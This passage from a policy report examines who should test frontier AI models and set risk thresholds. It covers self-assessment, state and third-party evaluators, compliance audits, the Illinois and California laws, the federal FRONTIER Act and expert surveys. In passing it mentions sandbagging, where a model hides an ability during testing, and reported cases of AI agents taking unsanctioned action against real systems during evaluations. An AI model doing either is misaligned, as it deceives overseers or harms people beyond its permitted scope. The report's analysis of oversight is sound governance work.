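Self-assessment is also the default in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but influence how companies sell and use the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found it in 90 of 136 provisions across such jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil and Kenya.

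The study counted individual provisions, so one long document can contribute several, and the total does not show how many countries rely on self-assessment. The provisions come from guidance, national strategies and draft proposals as well as laws. They cover assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of all provisions in the study are in binding law. Where duties exist, they mostly fall on companies that buy or use a model, because these governments cannot license or tax the foreign company that built it. The count is therefore poor evidence that self-assessment works, though it is good evidence that self-assessment is the easiest rule to write.

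The main reason to doubt developers' own checks is that a company that would lose money by crossing a threshold has an incentive to test less thoroughly. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites research on "sandbagging", in which someone prompts or trains a model to hide an ability or to aim for a particular score. A developer can also get a low score less deliberately, if it stops looking for better ways to draw out an ability once the score is comfortably low.

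### Testing by the state

A government tester has no product to sell and answers, at least indirectly, to the people who would suffer from a mistake. It can also use classified information, such as data about engineered pathogens that a thorough test for biological weapons might draw on. Some private staff can obtain security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues write that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material in some fields.

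Evidence from other industries gives some support to this view. Thurnherr and colleagues cite nine case studies in which public bodies, or private inspectors they appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging where risks were high and information was sensitive. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that too much state involvement can make the system less efficient.

Most existing government testers have less authority than the argument requires. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined lacked the power to act on its findings, and the British AI Security Institute lacks it too. A government also has to contain the models it tests. In July 2026 the British institute reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Two developers published similar accounts that month, so moving a dangerous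 test from a company to the state does not in itself make it safer.

### Third-party evaluators

Governments can have their own reasons to prefer a particular result. A ministry may want to buy the model for its armed forces or to help a national company stay ahead of foreign rivals. An evaluator independent of both the company and the state has neither motive, and a foreign government may be more willing to believe the evaluator's findings.

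Several evaluators can also repeat one another's work, which is useful while the methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. Outside assessment does not solve two problems the paper warns about: tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and there is little agreement on the main risks.

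A third-party evaluator usually needs the developer's permission and often its money, so it may be less independent than it looks. But it can try unusual methods more easily than a government can, and it can publish an embarrassing result more easily than a company can.

A developer can test continuously during training, a third-party evaluator can repeat the decisive tests before release, and a government can run the tests that depend on secret intelligence.

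### Building one biological test

Before anyone can run a test, someone has to write it, and that person influences the result by choosing the questions and the scoring. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four approaches:

- A safety institute writes the test itself. It can protect secrets and stay independent of the companies, but the work is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop.
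- An institute writes the test with contractors. This adds specialist knowledge and still allows the use of classified information, at the cost of more coordination.
- Institutes, foundations or AI companies pay third parties to write tests independently. More groups can then experiment and repeat one another's work, but public bodies have less control over quality.
- An AI company writes the test. It has the expertise and can do the job cheaply, but it has a conflict of interest.

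The memo offers nine criteria for choosing who should write a test. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, how sensitive the information is, how urgently the test is needed, and how much it matters that the author wants to prevent the harm. The other five concern the method, including how much access to a model the author needs and how much the work costs. Thurnherr and colleagues use these criteria first to identify who could write a given test, and then to decide who should.

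Writing a test of whether a model can help a novice rescue a failed virology experiment requires virologists, so an AI company or institute without any would have to hire them. Most of the material need not be secret, since Thurnherr and colleagues give laboratory troubleshooting as an example of something that evaluators can test without a security clearance. Judging by expertise and secrecy alone, a university with a grant could do the testing.

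A pandemic would mostly hurt people with no connection to the company, which is a reason to give the state a larger role. The memo recommends more involvement by publicly accountable bodies when both companies and third parties have competing incentives. If the test were urgently needed, speed might outweigh these reasons, in which case the fastest competent team should write it.

Who should write the test also depends on its form. A fixed set of questions works on any model, so the virologists could write it without seeing the model in question. But if the testers also had to find the prompts and software tools that get the most out of one particular model, they would need nearly as much access to write the test as to run it. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, the testers would also need to train the model further, because an attacker could do the same.

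For this test, the criteria seem to favour an institute working with contractors. Virologists could write the questions, the institute could keep the answers secret, and both could work on the company's premises when they needed deeper access. If the test concerned a particular dangerous pathogen and the answers came from classified data, the institute would have to write at least that part itself. A simple benchmark of biology knowledge would need much less state involvement, probably only a grant.

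Writing a test and judging its result are hard to separate completely. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator may need to know in detail how a test was built to interpret a score. So if the company writes the test and an outsider runs it, the company should give the outsider its records of the test's development.

### Following the rules and having good rules

An outsider can also check the company instead of the model. A compliance review examines whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review examines whether the framework, as the developer applies it, would keep risk acceptably low. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) focuses on compliance reviews that companies commission voluntarily. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to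 commission them.

A developer can pass a compliance review even though its threshold is far too lax. Suppose that attackers make 20 serious attempts a year to carry out a biological attack, and that a company sets its threshold at five extra percentage points on each attempt's chance of success. Its new model adds three points. The company runs every test it promised, finds that the model is below the threshold and releases it. A compliance reviewer would be right to pass the company, but the expected number of additional successful attacks would be

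$$20 \times 0.03 = 0.6 \text{ per year}$$

That is sixty times the 0.01 limit in the earlier example of a law on biological attacks. An adequacy reviewer who applied that limit would reject the company's framework, even if the company had followed it fully.

Something similar could have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold for a compliance reviewer to apply. A developer can also make compliance easier by changing its rules. After Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause, it could comply with its new policy in circumstances where the old one would have required it to stop.

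Compliance reviews are still useful. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. Reviews would also give an independent account to boards that depend on executives for information. Rival companies could benefit too, because some of them define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. Before relying on its competitor clause, for example, OpenAI could use a published review to help establish whether the rival had followed its stated precautions.

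Reviewing whether a framework is adequate is harder because the reviewer needs a standard from outside the framework. If no public authority has chosen a tolerable level of risk, the reviewer has to choose one. This gives a private evaluator much of the power that legislatures and companies are competing for.

### A compliance review in practice

Homewood and colleagues work through six choices that a company faces when it commissions a review, and combine the answers into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. The two ends of the range are far apart:

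| Choice | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm working with experts in the field |
| Evidence | Documents showing how the company intends to govern itself, such as published policies and organisation charts | Those documents, plus internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and computer code |
| Standard | The framework as written | A detailed list of controls based on the framework |
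| Publication | Only the fact that a review took place | A summary report for the public and detailed results for key stakeholders |
| Effect of non-compliance | No delay | Certain actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give outsiders very little assurance. An accountant could confirm from an organisation chart that a safety committee exists without learning whether it met before the last release. The public would hear that a review took place, but not whether the company passed. A company might reasonably begin this way to learn how reviews work, but it should not present the result as proof that it keeps its promises.

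Effective review depends largely on turning the framework into controls, which are specific requirements that a reviewer can confirm. For example, a reviewer can check whether testers ran a named evaluation at the model's highest settings before release, and whether the responsible committee recorded its reasons for accepting the result, but can do little with a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A list of controls would also expose gaps in the framework, such as a test without a pass mark, although the reviewer could not fill them without making policy for the company.

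Frequent changes to a framework, such as those Anthropic made in 2026, make an annual reviewer's job even harder, because the reviewer has to work out which version applied to each decision.

The comprehensive version creates a security risk by giving outsiders access to valuable secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services learned of a weakness during a cloud security review and later used it to reach sensitive data belonging to the bank Capital One. A developer can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and making them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviewers may also find weaknesses the company missed, which is why banks and cloud providers already accept private security reviews. The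 need for secrecy therefore justifies controlling reviewers' access, but it is a weak reason to refuse them access altogether.

Cost is a better reason for smaller companies to choose a lighter version, because some expenses, such as legal advice and managers' time, are not much lower for a small company. Employees may also speak less freely if they expect a reviewer to repeat what they say.

The comprehensive version would delay certain actions until the company complied in key areas, rather than every area. This is sensible because late paperwork should not hold up a release that is otherwise safe. But the company should name the key areas before the review begins. If it waited for the findings, it could decide that whatever it had failed to do was not important.

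### What the law requires in Europe and the states

The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest towards outside testing of the models themselves. A developer that signs the safety chapter of the final version, published in July 2025, agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. The developer can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code describes the expertise and security arrangements evaluators need but does not set up an authority to certify them.

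A developer may decline to sign the Code and show in another way that it meets the AI Act's duties, which include evaluating the model. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that places a binding duty of this kind on model developers. The EU's drafters relied more on self-assessment for compliance with a company's own framework. Homewood and colleagues report that the Code's third draft recommended that companies themselves assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks.

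California and New York rely mainly on developers' own assessments and disclosures (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), and neither state requires an audit.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a developer must retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance. The act requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the auditor also checks whether they do, but has no power to reject a lax threshold.

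The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that is not audited risks financial penalties under the act. Illinois therefore matches the annual timing of Homewood and colleagues' comprehensive version and requires more to be published, but developers do not have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model.

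California took the opposite approach in September 2026, when it set up a way to recognise auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Under the main law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must also plan how to suspend or remove an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity or false statements.

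The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but they would also help choose the standards for their own companies' assessors. Requiring competitors to take part may limit this problem, because a standard that favoured one company would probably disadvantage another. It would do less to prevent a standard that suited the whole industry.

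*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, a court may treat an audit that met the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Fear of such claims could therefore persuade some developers to pay for an audit, but those with the most to hide could choose not to.

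A companion law regulates AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report auditor misconduct, and the agency may remove offenders from the registry.

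Legislators softened the companion law's rules on auditor independence before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit. It also bars them from auditing a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditor could still join a company a month after finishing a favourable report on it.

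Virginia may follow California. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia legislators have asked a state commission to recommend a law on licensing AI auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois requires developers to start hiring auditors in January 2028, but California only has to publish its criteria by then. The first compulsory audits may therefore take place before any state has certified an auditor.

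### The federal proposal

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require compliance and adequacy reviews and assign them to different checkers. Its sponsors are Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties, including the Democrat Lori Trahan.

Every large developer would have to commission a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The auditor could see unredacted documents and interview staff, although the developer could restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted report.

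Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an adequacy assessment by a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would examine the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and report at least every six months. The assessment would cover models used only internally, which a check at release would miss.

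This would address the problem of a company that faithfully follows a lax threshold, because the verifier could tell the government that the framework itself was inadequate. But a developer with a dangerous model and only $4 billion in revenue would still need just the compliance audit.

Under the bill's general standard for these assessments, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. The bill sets no figure for how many expected deaths a given benefit would justify. The verifier would have to make that judgement, although the Commerce Department could narrow it through regulations.

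Under the bill, the verifier would also propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this flexibility because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. But verifiers can only propose methods that exist, and when the Institute for Security and Technology assessed OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law, it objected that the evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods nobody had yet developed. The FRONTIER Act would leave verifiers to invent those methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were good enough.

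If a verifier found a weakness, it would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not demand changes first. The developer would have 14 days to respond with a plan, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge it. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. It does not set a fine for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

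The government would have much stronger powers in an emergency. A private verifier that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives it a reason to be strict. But the bill would shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, but protection this broad leaves the licensing authority as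 almost the only check on careless verifiers.

OpenAI has supported part of the plan. In early September 2026, it asked Congress for mandatory rules that would include independent assessment and evaluation before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's proposal for outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for such a federal mandate.

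*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, reports that the bill would override state law on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including the Illinois act. If Congress passed it soon, the Illinois audits might never begin. A federal compliance audit would replace them within about a year, but adequacy assessments would take longer to start. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The duty to hire one would begin about 18 months after the bill became law if the department took the full 180 days and then issued a suitable licence immediately.

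That may never happen. LegiScan's legislative record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

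### Who chooses the checker

The laws and proposals differ much more in what they ask a checker to examine than in who hires it:

| Rule | Who picks and pays | Who accredits | What the checker examines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Nobody | The model | In use; signing is voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | Nobody | No outside check required | Enacted |
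| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developer | Nobody | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | State agency | Risks of an AI system or model | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | State registry | Compliance with state law | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 |
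| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Nobody | Compliance with the developer's framework | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification | Developer | Commerce Department | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Bill |

Under these rules, a developer that uses an outside checker can choose which one. California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules on compliance audits limit the influence this gives the developer by forbidding fees that depend on the result. The federal bill also bars the developer and the checker from having a financial interest in each other. But a developer could obey all of these limits and still hire the checker it expected to be most lenient.

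A public authority could instead assign the checker and charge the developer. The FRONTIER Act's provision for extra assessments comes closest to this. The Under Secretary could order one to test a verifier's earlier findings, to see whether the developer had made the recommended changes, or to respond to a serious incident. The order could go directly to a licensed verifier, so the government could get a second opinion from an organisation the developer had not chosen.

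## What expert surveys and published recommendations favour

The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave developers to set their own capability thresholds. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues put 98 statements to AI experts, and the statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest. The experts preferred a panel of stakeholders to set the limits and accredited third parties to check them. Most published recommendations from universities and civil society groups would have governments or regulators set the limits. Nobody asked the experts how much power the panel should have, so the two positions differ less than they appear to.

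### The survey with the OECD

Schuett and colleagues, from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, invited 379 people to take a survey. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers outside it. 166 people took part. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any question. About 127 gave their views on who should set thresholds, and about 115 on who should check whether a system has exceeded them.

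| Task | Statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Setting | Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Setting | Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Setting | Companies alone should set them for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
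| Setting | Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Checking | Accredited third parties should verify | 1.28 |
| Checking | State actors should verify | 0.89 |
| Checking | Companies should assess their own systems | 0.79 |
| Checking | Third-party auditors, accredited or not, should verify | 0.46 |

The experts did not want any one party to set thresholds alone, but they objected much more strongly to companies doing so than to governments, with scores a full point apart on a four-point range.

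Under the arrangement that scored −0.03, governments would set outer bounds and give high-level guidance, and each company would set its own thresholds. Several of the recommendations discussed below propose something similar. This score is harder to interpret because an average near zero could mean that most experts were neutral, or that half agreed and half disagreed. Schuett and colleagues conclude only that the experts had no strong opinion.

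None of the four statements on checking included the word "solely", so an expert could agree that the company, the state and an accredited third party should all check the same model. This explains how the same group could support self-assessment, at 0.79, and firmly reject letting companies set thresholds alone. They probably wanted both companies and outsiders to test the companies' models.

Accreditation made a large difference to the experts' support. The statement limited to accredited auditors scored 1.28, while the one that also covered unaccredited auditors scored 0.46, presumably because some experts objected to unaccredited auditors. The lower-scoring statement was also among the five that divided the experts most. Illinois, the only state that requires audits, does not require auditors to be accredited, so its law is closer to that statement.

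The experts most wanted checks before release (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41). Checks during training, when developers have their biggest advantage over outsiders, scored 0.83. By the time of release, an outsider with proper access can do much more of the checking.

### Conflicts of interest and the private sector

The statement with the most support in the survey (1.56) was that outsiders should get the information they need to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold. The statement with the next most support (1.54) was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. The experts also agreed (1.44) that companies may play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

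These answers help to explain why the experts rejected company control, but the second is weaker evidence than its score suggests, because few people would deny that conflicts of interest *can* influence a decision, and the statement covers governments as well as companies. The result on verification is more useful for policy because it supports giving outsiders access, regardless of which outsiders do the checking.

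Respondents from the private sector were less supportive of some forms of outside involvement. They gave an average rating of 0.50 to notifying an independent public body after a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among other respondents (a difference of 0.83 points, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.35). They were also roughly neutral (−0.08) on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which other respondents supported (0.70). If capability thresholds have to follow from a tolerable level of risk, whoever chooses that level limits what a company can write into its own framework.

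Only five such gaps appear in the results, and none is about who should set or check thresholds. That does not prove that the two groups agreed on those questions. The comparison may also rest on very few people. The five private-sector averages are all whole multiples of 1/12 and the other five are all whole multiples of 1/33, as one would expect from groups of 12 and 33 respondents. The private sector is also much broader than the frontier developers, and participants who agreed to be named include people from PwC and IBM as well as Google and Microsoft.

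The OECD also ran a public consultation, which drew 45 participants. Twelve stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. Five wanted compulsory third-party evaluation, through licensing or certification, for systems that exceed a threshold. Two said that companies should be responsible for assessing their own models under formal accountability rules. The respondents were few and self-selected, but their views were broadly similar to the survey's findings.

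### Limits of the sample and the questions

Schuett and colleagues describe their results as suggestive rather than authoritative. More than 60% of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Respondents may also be inclined to favour panels. The OECD's network brings together people from government, business, universities and civil society to advise on policy, and people who join such a group probably approve of that approach.

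A bigger problem is that the survey defined a threshold broadly, as any predefined point above which extra safety measures are necessary. That covers compute thresholds, capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines, but the experts could give only one set of answers about who should set them all. An expert who wanted a legislature to choose the tolerable risk, a standards body to define the tests and companies to draw up their own capability thresholds could not have said so, and might have chosen a panel of everyone as the nearest match.

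The experts also had no chance to say whether thresholds are a good idea, although some raised doubts in their comments. Four participants thought the fixed answers left too little room for people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions.

Finally, the answers are two years old. Behrens and Özcan found that most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not yet published a frontier safety policy at the end of October 2024. The experts responded before Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause, before OpenAI found a Critical capability in Astra and before any of the three state laws took effect. Those events could have shifted expert opinion in either direction.

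### A second survey and how it has been cited

Before the state laws, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks of large AI models (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). They approached 303 people who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons or discrimination, and 76 completed the survey. About 80% of the respondents worked at universities or non-profit organisations, and only six worked in industry.

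One of the 27 measures, "intolerable risk thresholds", would have companies monitor their models against red lines "set by a third-party, such as a standardisation organisation or regulator". Companies would also make technical, legal and organisational preparations to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed a red line. Between 51% and 78% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that the measure would effectively reduce the risk.

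Raman and colleagues cite this result to support their view that companies should not set risk tolerances alone. They treat the percentages as the share of experts who thought third parties needed to set the limits. The survey does not show this, because the measure combined limits set by a third party with a company's readiness to stop. An expert who thought only the halt would help, and did not care who set the limits, would still have agreed.

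To separate support for red lines from support for third-party involvement, Uuk and colleagues would have needed to ask about red lines that companies set for themselves. Suppose that 70% of experts thought third-party red lines would work. The survey would have produced that same figure whether 70% or only 20% thought company red lines would work, although experts would see the third party as adding nothing in the first case and as essential in the second.

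Uuk and colleagues also warn that agreement that a measure would work does not necessarily mean support for adopting it, since they did not ask respondents to weigh the costs. They told respondents to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. These conditions are hard to achieve, and several participants objected that the results depended heavily on them. The finding that 97% of the 76 experts considered the measure technically feasible is similarly limited. About two experts chose "not feasible", an option meant for measures that science or technology was not yet ready to support.

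An earlier version of the survey gives some indication of how the wording may have affected the ratings. At a conference in June 2024, 15 people rated 37 measures, and intolerable risk thresholds came top. The description they saw included the halt but did not mention a third party. One participant commented that such thresholds would be "Effective if identified by legitimate 3rd parties", and the later wording included a third party. Fifteen people are too few to prove much, but they evidently did not need a promise of outside control to rate the thresholds highly.

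The written comments support Raman and colleagues' position more strongly. Several experts stressed third-party evaluation and red lines defined in law, and others doubted that companies under competitive pressure would halt. But the strongest evidence for that position came six months after their paper, when Schuett and colleagues published the score of −1.43 for companies setting thresholds alone.

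In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 62–87% of the experts agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce risk, and nearly two-thirds put them among their ten preferred measures. The auditors "could be governments or independent third parties", so the result does not favour private evaluators over the state. A similar share, 70–86%, agreed that risk assessments before release would reduce risk, although the description of that measure did not require an outside assessor. In the comments, several experts warned that internal assessments might be biased towards release, and some doubted that governments had enough AI expertise to audit well.

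### What published recommendations propose

Survey respondents react to a list of options that someone else wrote, while people who write recommendations can divide the work as they like. Most of them give different parts of it to different bodies. The table includes four proposals by groups already mentioned in this section and three that appeared earlier: the red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and the European taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed. It also includes a consultation report by The Future Society, a civil society organisation, and its partners, which Raman and colleagues summarise.

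| Recommendation | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues (GovAI) | Companies for now, ultimately regulators | Companies estimate the risk and regulators verify the estimates | Regulators have more legitimacy, but risk estimates are still unreliable |
| Raman and colleagues (Berkeley) | The state, after consulting widely | Developers make a safety case, which safety institutes and regulators evaluate | Companies and societies differ in how much risk they will accept |
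| Behrens and Özcan (International Center for Future Generations) | Governments, ideally by international agreement | Developers prove safety and outside bodies inspect | Other dangerous industries work this way |
| Uuk and colleagues (Future of Life Institute and others) | A regulator, standards body or other third party | Governments or independent auditors | Companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest |
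| The Future Society | Participants in the Paris summit and the network of AI safety institutes | Developers and evaluators, following a common plan | Voluntary commitments need concrete thresholds |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | National governments, in line with global standards | An international audit of each country's rules | Companies could otherwise move to a country with lax rules |
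| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Governments, by treaty | National regulators and an international technical body | National limits are too easy to evade |
| Paskov and colleagues | A taskforce of researchers, for testing standards only | Developers, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office, with audits by the taskforce | Standards for tests need frequent updates |

None of the eight would let companies keep the final say over how much risk is tolerable. Paskov and colleagues do not assign that decision to anyone, and Koessler and colleagues would leave it with companies only until regulators are ready. Nearly all of the eight would still have the developer do much of the testing or produce the evidence of safety.

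In AI, companies decide which risks are acceptable, and states investigate only if a company lets them. Behrens and Özcan call this the reverse of good practice in other dangerous industries. They point to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when American regulators trusted financial institutions to manage their own risks and gave them little reason to limit the danger to the financial system.

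When companies set their own limits, the public's protection against the same danger can depend on which company built the model. Under the policies in force in late 2024, Anthropic had committed to halt development of a model that could help a science student create a pathogen. OpenAI would have withheld such a model from release but had not committed to halt its development.

The agreement among the table's eight rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the people involved work together. Schuett led the OECD survey and is also an author of the GovAI paper. Behrens took part in the OECD's public consultation, and Uuk took part in the workshops that informed the Berkeley paper. At least four people answered both surveys. This overlap doesn't make their arguments wrong, but a fairly small community has produced much of the evidence. Companies, ministries and people outside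 Europe and North America might have drawn up a different list.

### Panels that advise and panels that decide

Koessler and colleagues describe regulators as "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Experts in the OECD survey gave governments alone a score of −0.42 and panels 1.08. Much of the apparent conflict may come from the word "solely" in the survey. Experts could reject that option because they think governments should consult others before deciding, which is compatible with the claim about regulators, or because they think governments should not have the final say, which contradicts it.

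The meaning of a panel is just as uncertain. Suppose a panel has 12 members, three each from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and a proposal needs eight votes to pass. If seven members vote for a strict limit on biological risk, and the three company members and two others vote against it, the proposal fails by one vote.

If the panel decides, the strict limit fails and, unless another rule applies, each developer keeps the threshold it set for itself. The companies therefore keep control with only a quarter of the seats. If the panel only advises, a regulator can read both sides' arguments and still adopt the strict limit. The experts who supported panels could have meant either arrangement.

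Another result fits better with an advisory panel. When Schuett and colleagues asked who should provide input, the experts supported every group on the list. Academic and research institutions scored 1.43, civil society 1.28, intergovernmental organisations 1.19, companies 1.12 and the people most affected 1.04. The general public scored lowest, at 0.66, and some participants worried that people without technical knowledge could contribute little. The groups listed are nearly the same as those on the proposed panels, but here they would clearly inform someone else's decision.

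The experts also agreed, at 1.46, that government authorities should be able to enforce the actions that companies must take when a model exceeds a threshold. A panel has this power only if a legislature grants it, so a government would have to either adopt the panel's limit or give the panel legal authority. Either way, a public body would have accepted responsibility for the result.

The recommendations already combine the two roles. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to come from discussions among many stakeholders, including specialists in national security, environmental science and human rights. Researchers and civil society would assess how severe wider harms to society could be, but regulators would still set the acceptable level. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators can consult the public when they set a risk threshold, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in the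 1980s.

Advisers can influence a decision even when someone else makes it. Raman and colleagues' first draft, published in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop and written comments, they widened the scope to include harms such as large-scale discrimination. A panel advising a regulator could similarly influence which risks the law covers.

Koessler and colleagues and the surveyed experts probably do disagree about timing. In their GovAI paper, Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk thresholds now and regulators to take over later. The experts rated a similar sequence −1.03, but the statement they rated would have left companies in sole charge for the time being. Koessler and colleagues encourage regulators to start work at once, and they suggest ways to limit a company's discretion in the meantime. For example, if a model exceeded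 a risk threshold, the company might have to run further tests with third-party evaluators and notify its board or a regulator, which could have the right to veto the release. An expert who disliked sole company control might accept that version.

Some experts may still want a panel to make the final decision because they distrust governments as well as companies. Such a panel would make it harder for a single ministry to relax a limit to help a national champion. It would also give companies a vote on the rules they must follow and let unelected people make a decision about public safety. A future survey could measure how many experts accept this trade-off by asking who should decide after everyone has been consulted, with separate questions about the tolerable level of risk and the capability thresholds that follow from it.

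## Whether the tolerable level is a value judgement or a technical finding

The tolerable level of risk and the capability thresholds should be considered separately only if they are different kinds of question. If the tolerable level is a value judgement, an accountable public body should choose it, as supporters of public limits argue, but if it is mainly a matter of measurement, experts in measuring risk should. Many proposals split the work between public bodies and experts.

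The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would let public deliberation and governments determine how much risk society accepts, while companies and outside specialists do much of the modelling. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want regulators to set the tolerable level through democratically legitimate processes. Experts would then work out which combinations of test results and safeguards keep a model within that level.

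Shipping regulators have come close to treating the tolerable level as a technical finding. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators used aviation's safety record and airline revenues to calculate how much benefit should offset one expected death, then applied that ratio to ships. The arithmetic is technical, but it starts from a decision that aviation strikes the right balance between safety and benefit. AI regulators could not use the same method unchanged, because AI's benefits may include scientific discoveries, and revenue leaves out much of their value.

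The tolerable level is therefore a value judgement even when someone calculates it. The measurement may not be free of value judgements either. Participants at the Paris session on thresholds warned that numbers can hide such judgements, according to the OECD's account.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose that a legislature allows a model to add no more than 100 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. Using the formula from earlier, with one attempt per attacker per year, an evaluator calculates:

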